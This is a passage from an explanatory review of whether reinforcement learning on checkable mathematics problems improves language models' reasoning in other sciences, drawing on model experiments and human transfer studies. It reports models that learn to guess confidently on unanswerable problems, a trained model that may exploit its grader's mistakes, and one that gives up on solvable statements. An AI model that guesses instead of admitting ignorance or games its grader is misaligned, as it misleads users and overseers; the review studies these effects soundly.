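| Base model, 256 attempts | Nearly 100% | 92% | 96% |
| Trained model, 256 attempts | Nearly 100% | 0% | 50% |

Yue and colleagues found this pattern in Qwen and Llama models on mathematics, programming and problems that include pictures. In one run, pass@1 on the training problems rose from 26.1 to 42.5 percent while pass@256 fell. On a set of undergraduate problems, a base model with 32 billion parameters outscored its RLVR-trained version by about 9 points when each had 128 attempts per problem.

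With more attempts, a model is also more likely to guess the right answer by luck, so the researchers checked the reasoning on some of the hardest problems. Of the 25 hard grade-school problems the base model had solved, 24 had at least one solution with sound reasoning. The base model also assigned high probability to the trained model's solutions, though the researchers checked this on only two problems.

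A 7-billion-parameter model gained new ability from the much stronger DeepSeek-R1 by training to imitate its solutions. The trained model beat its base model no matter how many attempts each had.

Other results are mixed. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) argues that reinforcement learning can extend a model's abilities beyond those of its base model. In the BoxNet test by Cheng, Huang and colleagues, the trained model solved problems that the base model had failed 1,024 times. But *Counterexample Generation via Per-Theorem Symbolic Verifiers* fits Yue's account better, because reinforcement learning raised a fine-tuned model's success rate from 35 to 50 percent on one attempt but only from 64 to 68 percent within eight attempts.

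All these experiments used small models and short training runs, and Yue and colleagues suggest that larger-scale training might add new abilities. Outsiders can't repeat the test on the models behind the mathematical results of 2026 because they don't have the base models.

Even if RLVR only elicits abilities the base model already has, it could be very useful in fields such as medicine, where nobody can check hundreds of answers and the first one needs to be right. But elicitation alone couldn't give a model biological insights that its base model was incapable of producing.

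### Gains from random rewards

Some models get better at mathematics even when rewarded at random. Shao, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Spurious Rewards*, trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on mathematics problems and scored each attempt 1 or 0 at random. Its accuracy on MATH-500, a set of competition problems, rose 21.4 points from 49.4 percent. Rewarding correct answers raised it by 29.1 points, and rewarding only wrong answers raised it by 24.1. Random rewards had little effect on most Llama and OLMo models or made them worse.

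Shao and colleagues found that Qwen often reasoned by writing computer code, although it couldn't run the code. Before training, its answers with code were right 60.9 percent of the time, compared with 28.0 percent for answers without code. Training with random rewards increased the share of answers with code from 65 percent to over 90 percent.

With 65 percent code answers and 35 percent others, a rough estimate of accuracy is 0.65 × 60.9 + 0.35 × 28.0 = 49.4 percent, which matches the starting accuracy. If every answer used code and code answers stayed as accurate as before, accuracy would rise to only 60.9 percent. That 11.5-point increase is about half the observed gain, so more frequent use of code can't explain the whole gain unless code answers also became more accurate.

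In a 2026 revision, Shao and colleagues attribute the change in habits to the cap that GRPO places on each update. If the cap is 20 percent, a token with a probability of 1 percent can rise only to 1.2 percent in one update, while a token at 90 percent can rise to 100. Random rewards raise and lower token probabilities regardless of correctness, and the cap biases the result towards what the model already tended to write.

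*Checking the Checkers* (2026), a review of research on faulty rewards, describes two rival explanations for the gains from random rewards and treats the cause as unsettled. One is that strong models benefit more from random rewards because they produce fewer wrong answers that could be rewarded by chance. The other is contamination: Qwen had already seen the test problems. When given the first 60 percent of each MATH-500 problem, Qwen2.5-Math-7B reconstructed the rest in 54.6 percent of cases, compared with 3.8 percent for a Llama model. Random and other faulty rewards changed Qwen's score by −0.4 to +4.5 points on a 2025 competition held after its training data ended.

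Part of the gain may also come from a starting score that was too low. *Reasoning or Memorization?* (2025) argues that the prompt format held Qwen back before training, and Chandak, Goel and Prabhu list *Spurious Rewards* among several papers whose reported scores don't match official or standardised ones. The use of code can't be the only mechanism, because *Mirage or Method?* (2025) found that faulty rewards helped Llama on two tasks even though Llama almost never reasoned in code.

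In *Probe with Participation Trophies*, Mao, Yu and colleagues (2026) generated new arithmetic problems to reduce the risk of contamination. They trained copies of OLMo-2, an openly documented model, saved at successive stages of its development. The early copies hardly improved even with correct rewards. Later copies improved with correct rewards but not much with random ones. Copies saved after OLMo-2's developers began training it on high-quality and task-focused text sometimes improved a lot with random rewards too.

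A model's current score was a poor guide to how much it could improve. Two copies started at 3.5 percent, but after the same training with correct rewards, the best run of one reached 8.5 percent and the best run of the other reached 55 percent. The researchers also trained two copies on identical answers with identical random rewards. The copy from just after the new text was introduced gained an average of 13.7 points, and the copy from just before the introduction gained 2.9.

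Large gains from random rewards were unusual, however. In one set of 16 runs, the best rose from 13.5 to 80.0 percent, but the average gain was only 4.5 points. Picking out the lucky run requires an answer key, so random rewards aren't a way to train models in sciences without one.

These results fit the suggestion by Cheng, Hao and colleagues that reinforcement learning mostly brings out what a model has already read about. They are also a reason for studies of transfer to include a copy of the model trained with random rewards, to show how much of the improvement depends on learning to get the mathematics right.

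### Why a model forgets less when it learns from its own attempts

Reinforcement learning may also do well outside mathematics because it damages a model's existing abilities less than imitation does. In *RL's Razor*, Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025) trained Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct on mathematics, chemistry questions or the use of software tools, then tested older abilities, including common sense, general knowledge and programming. Scores on these tests hardly changed as the model learned the new task through reinforcement learning, but they fell with SFT, most sharply after training on mathematics.

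The researchers could predict the forgetting from how far training had moved the model's answers on the new task. They measured this with the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence:

KL = sum over possible answers of (base probability × ln(base probability ÷ trained probability))

Suppose a base model solves a problem by method A 40 percent of the time and by method B 10 percent of the time, and gets it wrong the other 50 percent. Reinforcement learning rewards both methods and roughly keeps their proportions, so the trained model might use A 78 percent of the time and B 20 percent, and get the problem wrong 2 percent of the time. If the worked solutions for SFT all use method B, the trained model might use A 2 percent of the time and B 96 percent, and also get the problem wrong 2 percent of the time. Both trained models are right 98 percent of the time, but the KL divergence from the base model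 is about 1.3 after reinforcement learning and 2.6 after SFT.

To test whether forgetting depends on where the solutions come from, the researchers used a version of reinforcement learning that learned only from the model's own correct attempts. It caused as little forgetting as GRPO. A method that also learned from wrong answers, but used answers written in advance by other models, caused about as much forgetting as SFT. In a small experiment with images of digits, SFT could cause even less forgetting than reinforcement learning when the researchers chose the labels that required the least change to the model. The KL divergence accounted for 96 percent of the variation in forgetting in that experiment and 71 percent in the language models.

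The theory fits the smaller changes that Huan and colleagues found after RLVR, but reinforcement learning can still cause forgetting. In Yang's experiment, RLVR on mathematics erased nearly half of what a model had gained from RLVR on science. Recently learned skills may be more fragile than the general abilities that Shenfeld and colleagues tested. Less forgetting can explain why a model stays good at biology, but not why it gets better.

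### Learning to find counterexamples

*Counterexample Generation via Per-Theorem Symbolic Verifiers* gives an extreme example of the damage imitation can do. The paper takes true theorems and removes one condition from each to make false ones. For instance, every prime number greater than 2 is odd. Without "greater than 2", the statement is false because 2 is a counterexample. A short program can check that 2 is prime and isn't odd.

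After SFT on 1,000 such counterexamples, the share of true theorems that Qwen3-4B recognised as true fell from 27 percent to zero when they were presented in the same format as its training data. Asked directly whether each theorem was true or false, it called 70 percent of the true ones false. It had learned to produce things that looked like counterexamples even when none existed. Reinforcement learning with a simple reward for success then raised recognition of true theorems to 66 percent, although the training included no true theorems.

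*Counterexample Generation via Per-Theorem Symbolic Verifiers* argues that transfer to other mathematics tests came from reinforcement learning, not from imitation (supervised fine-tuning). The evidence is mainly from grade-school word problems, where only reinforcement learning raised the score. On 100 college mathematics questions, fine-tuning raised the score from 34 to 54 percent and reinforcement learning then raised it to about 70 percent, though some of the improvement may be due to better formatting. The comparison was also unequal. Fine-tuning took less than five minutes, while reinforcement learning started from the fine-tuned model, used three and a half times as many problems and ran for about nine hours. All the tests were mathematical, so the study did not measure transfer to other sciences.

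### Facts that reasoning cannot supply

Careful reasoning from a false belief can still lead to a wrong answer. *ReasoningFlow* (2026), a study of the structure of models' reasoning, notes that when models check their own work, they mostly check whether the steps are logically valid. Consider a patient who takes clopidogrel, a drug that prevents blood clots, and omeprazole, which reduces stomach acid. A model might reason as follows:

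1. A liver enzyme called CYP2C19 makes clopidogrel inactive.
2. Omeprazole slows this enzyme down.
3. So clopidogrel stays active for longer, and its effect is stronger.
4. A stronger effect increases the risk of bleeding.
5. So the doctor should reduce the dose of clopidogrel.

The reasoning is sound, but the claim about what the enzyme does to clopidogrel is false. Clopidogrel is inactive until the enzyme helps turn it into its active form. Omeprazole therefore weakens clopidogrel, and the main danger is a clot. If omeprazole halves the amount of active drug and the doctor also halves the dose, the patient gets about a quarter of the intended amount.

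Rereading the argument wouldn't reveal the mistake, because none of its steps contradict each other. The model might catch the mistake if it remembered that regulators warn against combining omeprazole with clopidogrel because omeprazole makes clopidogrel less effective. Better reasoning can therefore expose a false belief only if the model also has a true one that conflicts with it. The model can also look up established facts, but not ones that nobody has discovered yet.

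An exam score doesn't show whether a model's mistakes come from its knowledge or its reasoning. An examiner can tell them apart by marking the facts and the logic of each answer separately, or by supplying a missing fact and asking the question again. If the model then answers correctly, the original problem was probably a lack of knowledge.

The distinction affects how much training on mathematics can help. Suppose a medical question depends on five facts, each of which the model has a 90 percent chance of knowing, and ten steps of reasoning, each with a 98 percent chance of being right. If these chances are independent, the model gets everything right about 48 percent of the time (0.9⁵ × 0.98¹⁰). Perfect reasoning would raise this only to 59 percent. A 98 percent chance of knowing each fact, with the original reasoning, would raise it to 74 percent.

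In the experiment by Huan and colleagues, RLVR on mathematics helped much less with healthcare exams than with GPQA. This may be because the healthcare exams depend more on facts, though the two tests differ in other ways too.

### Guessing instead of admitting ignorance

Training on checkable problems can make a model less likely to answer "I don't know". In ordinary RLVR every problem has an answer, so "I don't know" always scores 0. A wild guess occasionally scores 1, so training encourages guessing.

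In *The Hallucination Tax of Reinforcement Finetuning*, Shi, Zhao and Song (2025) measured this effect with problems that lack a single answer. In one problem, someone writes consecutive whole numbers on a blackboard and erases one, leaving an average of 35 7/17. The original problem also said that the numbers started at 1, which makes the erased number 7. Without that condition, 7 and 37 both fit, but a model trained in the usual way assumed that there were 18 numbers and answered 37.

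In one test, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct declined to answer 30 percent of unanswerable word problems before reinforcement learning and only 8 percent afterwards. The researchers then repeated the training with 10 percent of the problems replaced by unanswerable ones and rewarded the model for saying "I don't know" to those. After this training, it declined 85 percent of the unanswerable word problems. It also declined 99 percent of unanswerable factual questions, such as where all aliens live, compared with 9 percent after ordinary training.

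The score of 99 percent on unanswerable factual questions seems to show that learning to recognise bad mathematics problems carries over to factual questions. However, a model that refused nearly every factual question would score the same, and Shi and colleagues cannot rule this out because all their answerable questions were mathematical. The change also reduced accuracy on grade-school problems from 90 to 85 percent and on a small set of competition problems from 57 to 50 percent.

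The 2026 counterexample study suggests that the design of the reward matters a great deal. One version gave partial credit of up to 0.35 for failed counterexamples that met some of the conditions, and −0.20 for saying that no counterexample existed. Another version gave 0 for both. The two resulting models found counterexamples almost equally often, 49 and 46 percent of the time. But the model trained with partial credit recognised only 33 percent of true theorems, half as many as the other, apparently because it had learned from partial credit to give a bad answer rather than none. The other model was more cautious, which had a small drawback. It wrongly gave up on 10 percent of the false statements, compared with 2 percent for the model trained with partial credit.

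These models had at most 8 billion parameters, so we can't infer from the results how often the leading models of late 2026 guess when they should decline. Developers could include unanswerable problems in their training, but these are hard to write even in mathematics. When Shi and colleagues had OpenAI's o3-mini turn ordinary problems into unanswerable ones, it succeeded only 87 percent of the time, and the two researchers who checked its work agreed only moderately. Writing such problems would be harder in medicine, where experts often disagree about whether the evidence is enough to answer a question.

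## Whether learning mathematics makes people better reasoners elsewhere

Sébastien Bubeck's hope that proofs will teach models to correct themselves in any science resembles an old belief about students. Plato thought that arithmetic made even slow pupils quicker at other subjects. Nisbett writes in *Can Reasoning Be Taught?* that the Western world believed for 2,500 years that people could learn abstract rules and use them to reason about everyday life. Sceptics can point out that brilliant specialists sometimes talk nonsense about other fields. Psychologists have found some support for both sides, but less evidence about mathematics than one might expect.

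### Formal discipline

According to the theory of formal discipline, learning an abstract system of rules, such as mathematics, logic or Latin grammar, improves reasoning in general. The theory helped justify European school curricula for centuries, until psychologists began testing it around 1900. Thorndike and Woodworth (1901), in *The Influence of Improvement in One Mental Function*, trained people in one small skill and measured the effect on similar ones. In one experiment, people estimated the areas of rectangles and learned the true area after each guess, much as a model in RLVR receives a score after each attempt. They became more accurate with practice, but they improved less at estimating the areas of other shapes without being told the true areas, and some didn't improve on those shapes at all.

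Thorndike and Woodworth concluded that practice carries over only where two tasks share elements, such as a fact or habit useful in both. For example, one person who had noticed a tendency to guess too low with one shape corrected for it with the other shapes too.

*Advanced Mathematical Study and the Development of Conditional Reasoning Skills* (Attridge and Inglis, 2013) describes a later study by Thorndike, from 1924, of how a year of various school subjects affected scores on an intelligence test. Students of French, chemistry and trigonometry made small gains, while arithmetic, geometry and algebra had almost no effect. This is evidence against the idea that mathematics improves thinking in general, but an intelligence test could easily miss an improvement in one particular kind of reasoning.

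### Graduate training in four fields

Lehman, Lempert and Nisbett (1988), in *The Effects of Graduate Training on Reasoning*, argued that psychologists had rejected formal discipline too quickly, on the basis of narrow tasks that were nothing like years of immersion in a subject. They tested graduate students in psychology, medicine, law and chemistry at the University of Michigan in their first year, and tested many of them again at the start of their third. The questions were of these kinds:

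- **Statistics:** Two weeks into a baseball season, the best batter often has an average of about .450, but nobody has ever kept that up for a whole season. Why? (The early average may be luck.)
- **Research method:** A mayor credits his police chief with a 12 percent fall in crime. What would most weaken the claim? (Crime fell by 18 percent in two similar cities nearby.)
- **Conditional reasoning:** Everyone entering a country needs a cholera vaccination. Each passenger's form shows travel plans on one side and vaccinations on the other. Which forms must an official turn over? (Those marked "entering" and those that don't list cholera.)

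A fourth set tested verbal reasoning, in which all four groups improved slightly.

Lehman and colleagues combined the statistics and method questions into one score. They reported t statistics, which we can convert into a rough effect size, the average change divided by the standard deviation of the changes:

effect size = t ÷ √(number of students)

For the 87 medical students, t was 3.09 on statistics and method, so the effect size is 3.09 ÷ 9.33, or about 0.33. The same calculation for the other groups gives:

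| Field | Students tested twice | Statistics and method | Conditional reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Psychology | 24 | 1.10 | 0.47 |
| Medicine | 87 | 0.33 | 0.35 |
| Law | 77 | 0.13 (not significant) | 0.33 |
| Chemistry | 18 | Below 0.24 (not significant) | Below 0.24 (not significant) |

The gains match what each field teaches. Psychologists and doctors deal with chance and causes that are hard to separate. Lawyers deal with permissions and obligations, which have the same logical form as the vaccination problem. Chemistry students meet little of either kind of problem in their first two years. Reasoning learned at university can therefore carry over to everyday life, but people seem to gain the particular kinds they practise.

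The chemistry group was so small that the study could have missed an effect as large as the one in medicine. A second study at the University of California, Los Angeles, makes the result more convincing. Lehman and colleagues compared different students in their first and third years. On statistics and method, chemists scored 29 percent in the first year and 34 percent in the third, which was not a statistically significant difference. Psychologists in social-science branches scored 41 percent in the first year and 64 percent in the third, while those in natural-science branches, such as physiological psychology, scored 47 and 36 percent. This last comparison included only 17 people, but they had studied statistics too, so formal teaching may not be enough without practice on everyday questions.

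Lehman and colleagues describe earlier experiments with similar results, in which an entire course in logic didn't help people with problems like the one about vaccination forms, but a brief lesson about obligations did. Skill in formal proof therefore may not automatically improve informal argument.

Lehman and colleagues didn't test mathematics students. Like chemistry, mathematics gives students little practice with chance events and causes that are hard to separate, unless they study statistics. If the pattern holds for mathematics, studying pure mathematics should do little to help a person judge a clinical trial.

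### What a year of mathematics changed

Attridge and Inglis gave the same tests to two groups of students in England, aged about 16, at the start and end of the first year of their two-year A-level courses. One group had 44 mathematics students, and the other had 38 English literature students who weren't taking mathematics.

The main test had 32 questions about abstract "if" statements, such as "if there is a T on the card, there is a 7". The table shows four conclusions people might draw from such a statement, and how much more or less often the mathematics students accepted each after a year. The effect sizes are comparable to those above.

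| Information about the card | Conclusion | Valid in standard logic? | Change over the year |
|---|---|---|---|
| It has a T | It has a 7 | Yes | +0.41 |
| It has no T | It has no 7 | No | −0.61 |
| It has a 7 | It has a T | No | −0.47 |
| It has no 7 | It has no T | Yes | −0.45 |

The literature students showed no significant change on any of them. The mathematics students' overall agreement with standard logic rose by 0.49, because they rejected more fallacies. But they became less willing to draw the valid conclusion in the last row. Their answers shifted most (by 0.88) towards treating an "if" statement as irrelevant when its first part is false.

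Both kinds of change matter for science. "If the drug works, the patients will recover; they recovered, so the drug works" has the same form as the fallacy in the third row, and mathematics made students warier of it. "If this gene is essential for the disease, removing it will prevent the disease; removing it doesn't, so the gene isn't essential" has the form of the last row. Scientists need this inference to reject a hypothesis, and the students accepted it less often. But the test used abstract letters and numbers, so we don't know whether the students would have reasoned the same way about drugs or genes.

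Attridge and Inglis suggest that school mathematics mostly trains people to reason forwards, from an assumption to its consequences. Students do this constantly when solving equations, even though their course includes nothing on the logic of "if". Only one of the 929 exam questions the researchers checked contained an explicit "if…then" sentence. Students only later learn proof by contradiction, which requires the inference in the last row.

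### Who chooses mathematics

Simply comparing mathematicians with other people can't show whether mathematics improved their reasoning. Lehman and colleagues cite a newspaper article that recommended Latin and Greek because students who took them scored 100 points higher on a verbal admissions test. Those students may already have been more able, or may have attended better schools. *Does mathematics training lead to better logical thinking and reasoning?* compares groups ranging from students in introductory courses to academics, and has the same problem because people who reason well may be more likely to continue with mathematics.

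The students in Attridge and Inglis's study also differed from the start. The mathematics group averaged 9.6 out of 18 on a test of abstract puzzles, compared with 6.9 for the literature group, and was better at resisting tempting wrong answers. However, the two groups began with similar scores on the "if" questions, and the difference in their progress remained after the researchers adjusted for earlier grades and both abilities. A student's course predicted the change in reasoning about "if", while changes in those abilities didn't. So something about studying mathematics probably caused the change, but the researchers caution that it might not happen to students who are forced to take the subject.

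Lehman and colleagues dealt with selection by testing the same people twice and by checking that first- and third-year students at Michigan had similar admission scores. They also tracked those who left. Nearly half of the chemistry students had left by the third or fourth year, and the weaker ones were more likely to leave. Their departure should have made the remaining chemistry students appear to improve, which makes the lack of improvement more striking. But these checks don't rule out that people who choose psychology are readier to learn statistics than people who choose chemistry.

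Experiments that train identical copies of a language model on different subjects avoid this problem.

### Chess, music and memory training

The psychologists Giovanni Sala and Fernand Gobet, with colleagues, have combined the results of many experiments on whether chess, music lessons or memory exercises improve people's other abilities. They found that people generally improve at tasks similar to those they practise. But gains in school subjects or general intelligence fell to around zero when the comparison group did another engaging activity and the analysis accounted for unpublished negative results.

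Others dispute how firmly the data support this. Emmanuel Bigand and Barbara Tillmann reanalysed the music studies and found a small benefit. Some memory-training researchers object that averaging results across many different programmes can hide the few that work. Still, any far transfer from these activities seems to be small and hard to detect.

These reviews are only indirect evidence about mathematics, which has more in common with physics or economics than chess does. But chess has an excellent verifier, since the rules determine who has won, and prompt, accurate feedback can evidently make someone very good at a game without making them much better at anything else. The reviews also support a conclusion about models from the training experiments, that the fair comparison is with other training, because almost any absorbing practice may help a little.

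### Experts outside their field

In 1983 James Voss and colleagues asked several groups how they would improve the Soviet Union's poor harvests if they were in charge of its agriculture. Specialists on the Soviet Union first worked out the problem's causes, including its history and politics, then developed a solution and considered objections. Chemists with advanced training mostly listed separate causes and remedies, much as students did. Their scientific training apparently didn't help them much with an unfamiliar political problem.

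But the chemists also knew far less about the Soviet Union. An expert can't consider how local officials would obstruct a reform without knowing what local officials do. The experiment therefore can't show whether the chemists lacked reasoning skills or just the knowledge they needed to use them.

A study by Samuel Wineburg, which Ballantyne (2018) describes in *Epistemic Trespassing*, separates the two slightly better. Wineburg gave historians and high-school students conflicting documents about a battle in the American Revolution. Specialists in American history did best, but historians of other places and periods did better than the students. They knew to ask who had written each document and why. This is fairly near transfer, from one part of history to another.

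### Regularity and prompt feedback

Even within a profession, experience doesn't always lead to skill. Daniel Kahneman studied faulty intuitions and Gary Klein studied experts with excellent ones, but in *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise* (2009) they largely agree about when to trust an expert's quick judgement. The environment must be regular enough to offer reliable clues, and the expert must have had long practice with rapid, unambiguous feedback. Experienced nurses could detect infections in newborn babies before blood tests did. In Philip Tetlock's study of long-term political forecasts, highly educated specialists were no more accurate than ordinary newspaper readers.

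The condition about feedback closely resembles a verifiable reward, since both people and models learn well when they soon find out whether they were right. Kahneman and Klein cite a review that found expertise among mathematicians, physicists and chess masters, and poor performance among stockbrokers, clinical psychologists and court judges. Nurses and physicians appeared on both lists because they were good at some of their tasks and bad at others, so human experts can be jagged too, even within one job.

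The sceptical argument about checking leaves out the condition about regularity, which is that practice can only teach patterns that exist. Share prices have an almost perfect verifier, since a program can instantly check a forecast of yesterday's price. But Kahneman and Klein think nobody can reliably predict them from public information, because any useful information would already have affected the price. A faster verifier therefore wouldn't help a model learn to predict share prices. It could help a model learn much of biology, where cells behave regularly in many ways but experiments take a long time.

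Feedback can also mislead. Kahneman and Klein mention an early twentieth-century physician who had hunches about which patients would develop typhoid. He checked by feeling their tongues, but he didn't wash his hands, so he infected them and his predictions came true. A training program with such a verifier would reward the hunches and make them more frequent.

The comparison with RLVR isn't exact, because Kahneman and Klein wrote about judgements that come to mind almost at once, whereas a model trained on mathematics may reason for hours.

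### Epistemic trespassing

Ballantyne uses the term "epistemic trespassers" for experts who pass judgement in fields where they lack competence. His main example is Linus Pauling, who won Nobel prizes for chemistry and peace, then claimed that huge doses of vitamin C could cure colds and treat other diseases. Medical researchers tested such treatments and found that they didn't work as he claimed.

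Ballantyne says expertise requires enough evidence about a field and enough skill to interpret it. A trespasser, meaning an expert who judges questions in another field, may lack either or both. Some trespassers defend themselves by claiming that their skills transfer, but he thinks they seldom have good reason to believe this. They usually have no record of success in the new field, and general advice such as "consider other explanations" doesn't help much if they don't know what the other explanations are.

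Research on when learning carries over shows that knowing a principle helps, but people also have to notice that it applies. In a 1941 experiment, boys shot at an underwater target, and those who had learned how water bends light adjusted faster when the target moved to a new depth. In another experiment, people who had worked on a problem about warfare often failed to solve a medical problem with the same underlying structure.

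People can also apply mathematics where it doesn't fit. When researchers told schoolchildren that a ship carried 26 sheep and 10 goats and asked how old the captain was, about three-quarters gave a number. One boy explained that he had only needed to add. After reinforcement learning on mathematics, some language models make the same kind of mistake by answering problems that have no single answer.

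Other writers think Ballantyne is too strict. Levy and Varley, in *Mind the guardrails*, argue that trespassers have the relevant skills and evidence more often than most philosophers recognise, but must also know when and to whom to defer. Noahpinion's *Epistemic trespassing, or epistemic squatting?* objects that Ballantyne ignores how outsiders can help. This is reasonable, since an outsider can ask a valuable question without being able to answer it. But Ballantyne is criticising outsiders' confident opinions, and he accepts that people may investigate questions beyond their competence, preferably with help from specialists.

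### From people to models

A language model has read far more about Soviet agriculture than Voss's chemists had, so their failure is weak evidence that a model trained on mathematics would also fail. In Ballantyne's terms, the model has much of the evidence but may lack the skills to interpret it. Training on mathematics could supply some of those skills, but the studies of students suggest it would help most where the reasoning is similar to mathematics, as in long deductions, and much less with noisy data.

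A model that had read everything would still lack some of the knowledge experts have, even if it had picked up no false beliefs. The nurses who could recognise infections early couldn't at first explain to researchers how they did it. Detailed questioning revealed a range of signs, some of which weren't yet in the medical literature. A few were the opposite of the signs in adults, so a model that reasoned carefully from what it had read about adults could have reached the wrong conclusion.

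Computers can also learn in conditions where people fail to. Kahneman and Klein cite a review of 136 studies that compared human judgement with simple statistical formulas, mostly in psychology and medicine. The formulas did better in 63 studies and people in eight, with little difference in the rest. Formulas can detect weak patterns and apply them consistently. But they need records of the outcomes of many similar cases, so they are more useful for predicting relapses than for explaining a disease nobody has seen before.

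Human studies can't settle what happens inside a model, but their questions could be adapted into a better test than another science exam. Researchers could write new questions like the ones about the batter, the police chief and the vaccination forms, and give them to two copies of a base model, one trained further on mathematics and the other on an equal amount of other material. If the mathematics-trained copy did better only on the vaccination forms, its training would have improved its logic but not its ability to judge evidence.

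## Training rewards where there is no answer key

In fields such as medicine and economics, a program often can't give a model the quick feedback that RLVR needs, so developers have looked for other ways to score answers.

In fields without clear verifiable rewards, questions often have a recorded correct answer, and grading is hard only because a right response may be worded differently. For open research questions, nobody knows the answer yet. Several methods that researchers describe as working without a verifier still need a reference answer, meaning a correct answer stored with the question.

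| Source of the score | What developers need for each question |
|---|---|
| Another model compares the response with the reference answer | A reference answer |
| The probability that the model itself gives to the reference answer | A reference answer |
| A judge model ticks off the criteria in a rubric | A rubric, which a model or an expert often writes from a reference answer |
| The probability that a second model gives to the response | Only the question |
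| A model that has learned to mark proofs | Only the question, once experts have marked enough proofs to train the marker |
| An experiment, a simulation or a later event | A way to run the test, or time to wait |

### Verifiers that understand different wordings

Suppose the reference answer to a physics question is 4.9 J and a model answers 4.9 N·m. These are the same amount of energy, but a simple matching rule rejects the answer. In *General-Reasoner*, Ma, Liu and colleagues (2025) trained a small model with 1.5 billion parameters to handle such cases. It receives the question, the reference answer and the response's short final answer, reasons briefly, and outputs "true" or "false".

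They used it to train Qwen models on about 230,000 questions from the web in subjects including physics, chemistry, finance and the humanities. They left out questions that Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash got right on all eight attempts or on none. A response without a recognisable answer scored −0.5. A right answer scored 1, minus up to 0.5 if its length differed from the reference answer's.

The 14-billion-parameter version of Qwen2.5 improved from 53.3 to 66.6 percent on MMLU-Pro and from 30.7 to 39.5 percent on SuperGPQA, a set of graduate-level questions in 285 disciplines. On MMLU-Pro, the 7-billion-parameter version gained about 17 points in mathematics and chemistry but only about 7 in biology and law.

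The learned verifier accepted 78.7 percent of a sample of answers that Gemini had judged correct, while the matching rule accepted 22.2 percent. The sample contained no answers that Gemini had judged wrong, so these figures don't show how often either method accepts wrong answers. The choice of verifier made less difference to training, where rejecting a right answer wastes an attempt but doesn't reward a wrong answer. After 120 steps, a model trained with the learned verifier scored 60.1 percent on MMLU-Pro, and a model trained with the rule scored 58.1 percent. On SuperGPQA, they scored 30.5 and 30.1 percent.

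Su, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Crossing the Reward Bridge*, used Chinese university exam questions in at least 48 subjects. They removed the wrong options from multiple-choice questions, so the model had to write its own answer. Their verifier was a 7-billion-parameter model that had learned from 160,000 judgements by the much larger Qwen2.5-72B. They tried it with plain yes-or-no rewards and with a softer version:

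soft reward = probability that the verifier outputs "yes", given the question, the reference answer and the last step of the response

A soft reward is the probability the verifier assigns to an answer being a match, so a 60 percent probability scores 0.6 instead of 0 or 1. With one training algorithm, accuracy on the exam questions rose from 15.0 percent to 24.2 percent with a matching rule, 27.3 percent with yes-or-no rewards and 31.2 percent with soft rewards. With another algorithm, soft rewards had no advantage.

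The model trained with soft rewards improved about as much in the humanities (from 15.2 to 35.6 percent) and social sciences (14.9 to 32.8) as in science, technology and mathematics (16.3 to 32.7). So RLVR can work in a field where responses seem hard to verify, as long as the questions come with answers.

These scores probably overstate how much the model learned about the subjects. The trained 7-billion-parameter model beat Qwen2.5-72B, which scored 22.6 percent, but it seems unlikely to have known more economics or law than the larger model. It may have learned what this exam's answers usually look like. Qwen2.5-72B also marked the final test, so the trained model could have benefited from any mistakes the verifier had learned from Qwen2.5-72B. However, Qwen2.5-72B's marks agreed closely with those of GPT-4o, a model from a different company.

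### Using the model's own probabilities

A separate verifier takes up memory and can make mistakes. Zhou, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcing General Reasoning without Verifiers*, therefore proposed VeriFree, which uses the probabilities of the model in training. The model writes its reasoning, and the training program replaces the model's final answer with the reference answer. The reward is

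reward = P(reference answer | question, reasoning)

Suppose the right answer is 6 apples. After reasoning that leads to 6, the model might assign "6" a probability of 0.9, while after reasoning that leads to 7, it might assign "6" a probability of 0.02. Training then makes the first line of reasoning more likely. If only one wording of the answer is correct, the average reward equals the model's chance of answering correctly, so VeriFree optimizes the same quantity as RLVR. Its rewards also vary less by chance, because they don't depend on which answer the model writes.

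In their experiments, Qwen3-8B rose from 59.8 to 67.2 percent on MMLU-Pro and from 31.0 to 38.0 percent on SuperGPQA. With the verifier from *General-Reasoner*, it reached 65.9 and 37.1 percent.

VeriFree is less suitable for long answers, which people can word in many ways. Zhou and colleagues used only questions whose answers had fewer than seven tokens. The reward is the probability of the reference answer, which is the product of the probabilities of its tokens. If an answer has ten tokens and each has a probability of 0.9, the reward is 0.35. If one of those tokens instead has a probability of 0.01, because the model would have used a synonym, the reward drops to 0.004.

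*RLPR* (2025) reduces this problem by averaging the token probabilities instead of multiplying them. The average in the last example is 0.81, so a synonym lowers the score only a little. But if the unlikely token is "not", the response may mean the opposite of the reference answer and still score well.

Xiao, Xu and Cao (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning with Conditional Expectation Reward*, instead compare the model's answer with the reference answer across several pieces of reasoning. If a is the model's answer, a* is the reference answer and s₁, s₂ and so on are the pieces of reasoning, the reward is

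reward = Σ P(a | sⱼ) × P(a* | sⱼ) ÷ Σ P(a | sⱼ)

An answer scores well if the reasoning that tends to produce it also tends to produce the reference answer. One of their examples is the question "Is quantum physics deterministic?", with the reference answer "No". Suppose the model has written three pieces of reasoning, the last of which is mistaken:

| | P("It is not deterministic") | P("Yes") | P("No"), the reference |
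|---|---|---|---|
| Reasoning 1 | 0.3 | 0.02 | 0.6 |
| Reasoning 2 | 0.2 | 0.02 | 0.7 |
| Reasoning 3 | 0 | 0.9 | 0.05 |

"It is not deterministic" scores (0.3 × 0.6 + 0.2 × 0.7) ÷ 0.5 = 0.64, although it doesn't match the reference answer word for word. "Yes" scores about 0.08.

This method can give partial credit to wrong answers. Xiao and colleagues report a question about how many multiples of 7 below 1,000 end in 3. The right answer, 14, scored 0.752, but 13 scored 0.313. The answer 13 is wrong, though they treat its score as a sensible reward for coming close. The method also depends on how likely the model already considers each answer. If the model rates two drugs as equally likely whatever reasoning it produces, both answers score 0.5 and it learns nothing from the question.

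### How much these methods add to training on mathematics

Xiao and colleagues compared several rewards for training Qwen3-8B on either 50,000 university-level questions outside mathematics or 7,500 mathematics problems.

| Training questions | Reward | MMLU-Pro | SuperGPQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (base model) | None | 51.9 | 27.0 |
| Outside mathematics | Exact match with the reference answer | 66.2 | 36.2 |
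| Outside mathematics | Matching rules | 66.6 | 37.7 |
| Outside mathematics | Learned verifier from *General-Reasoner* | 67.3 | 37.7 |
| Outside mathematics | VeriFree | 65.4 | 35.5 |
| Outside mathematics | Conditional Expectation Reward | 69.7 | 38.4 |
| Mathematics only | Matching rules | 65.8 | 35.1 |

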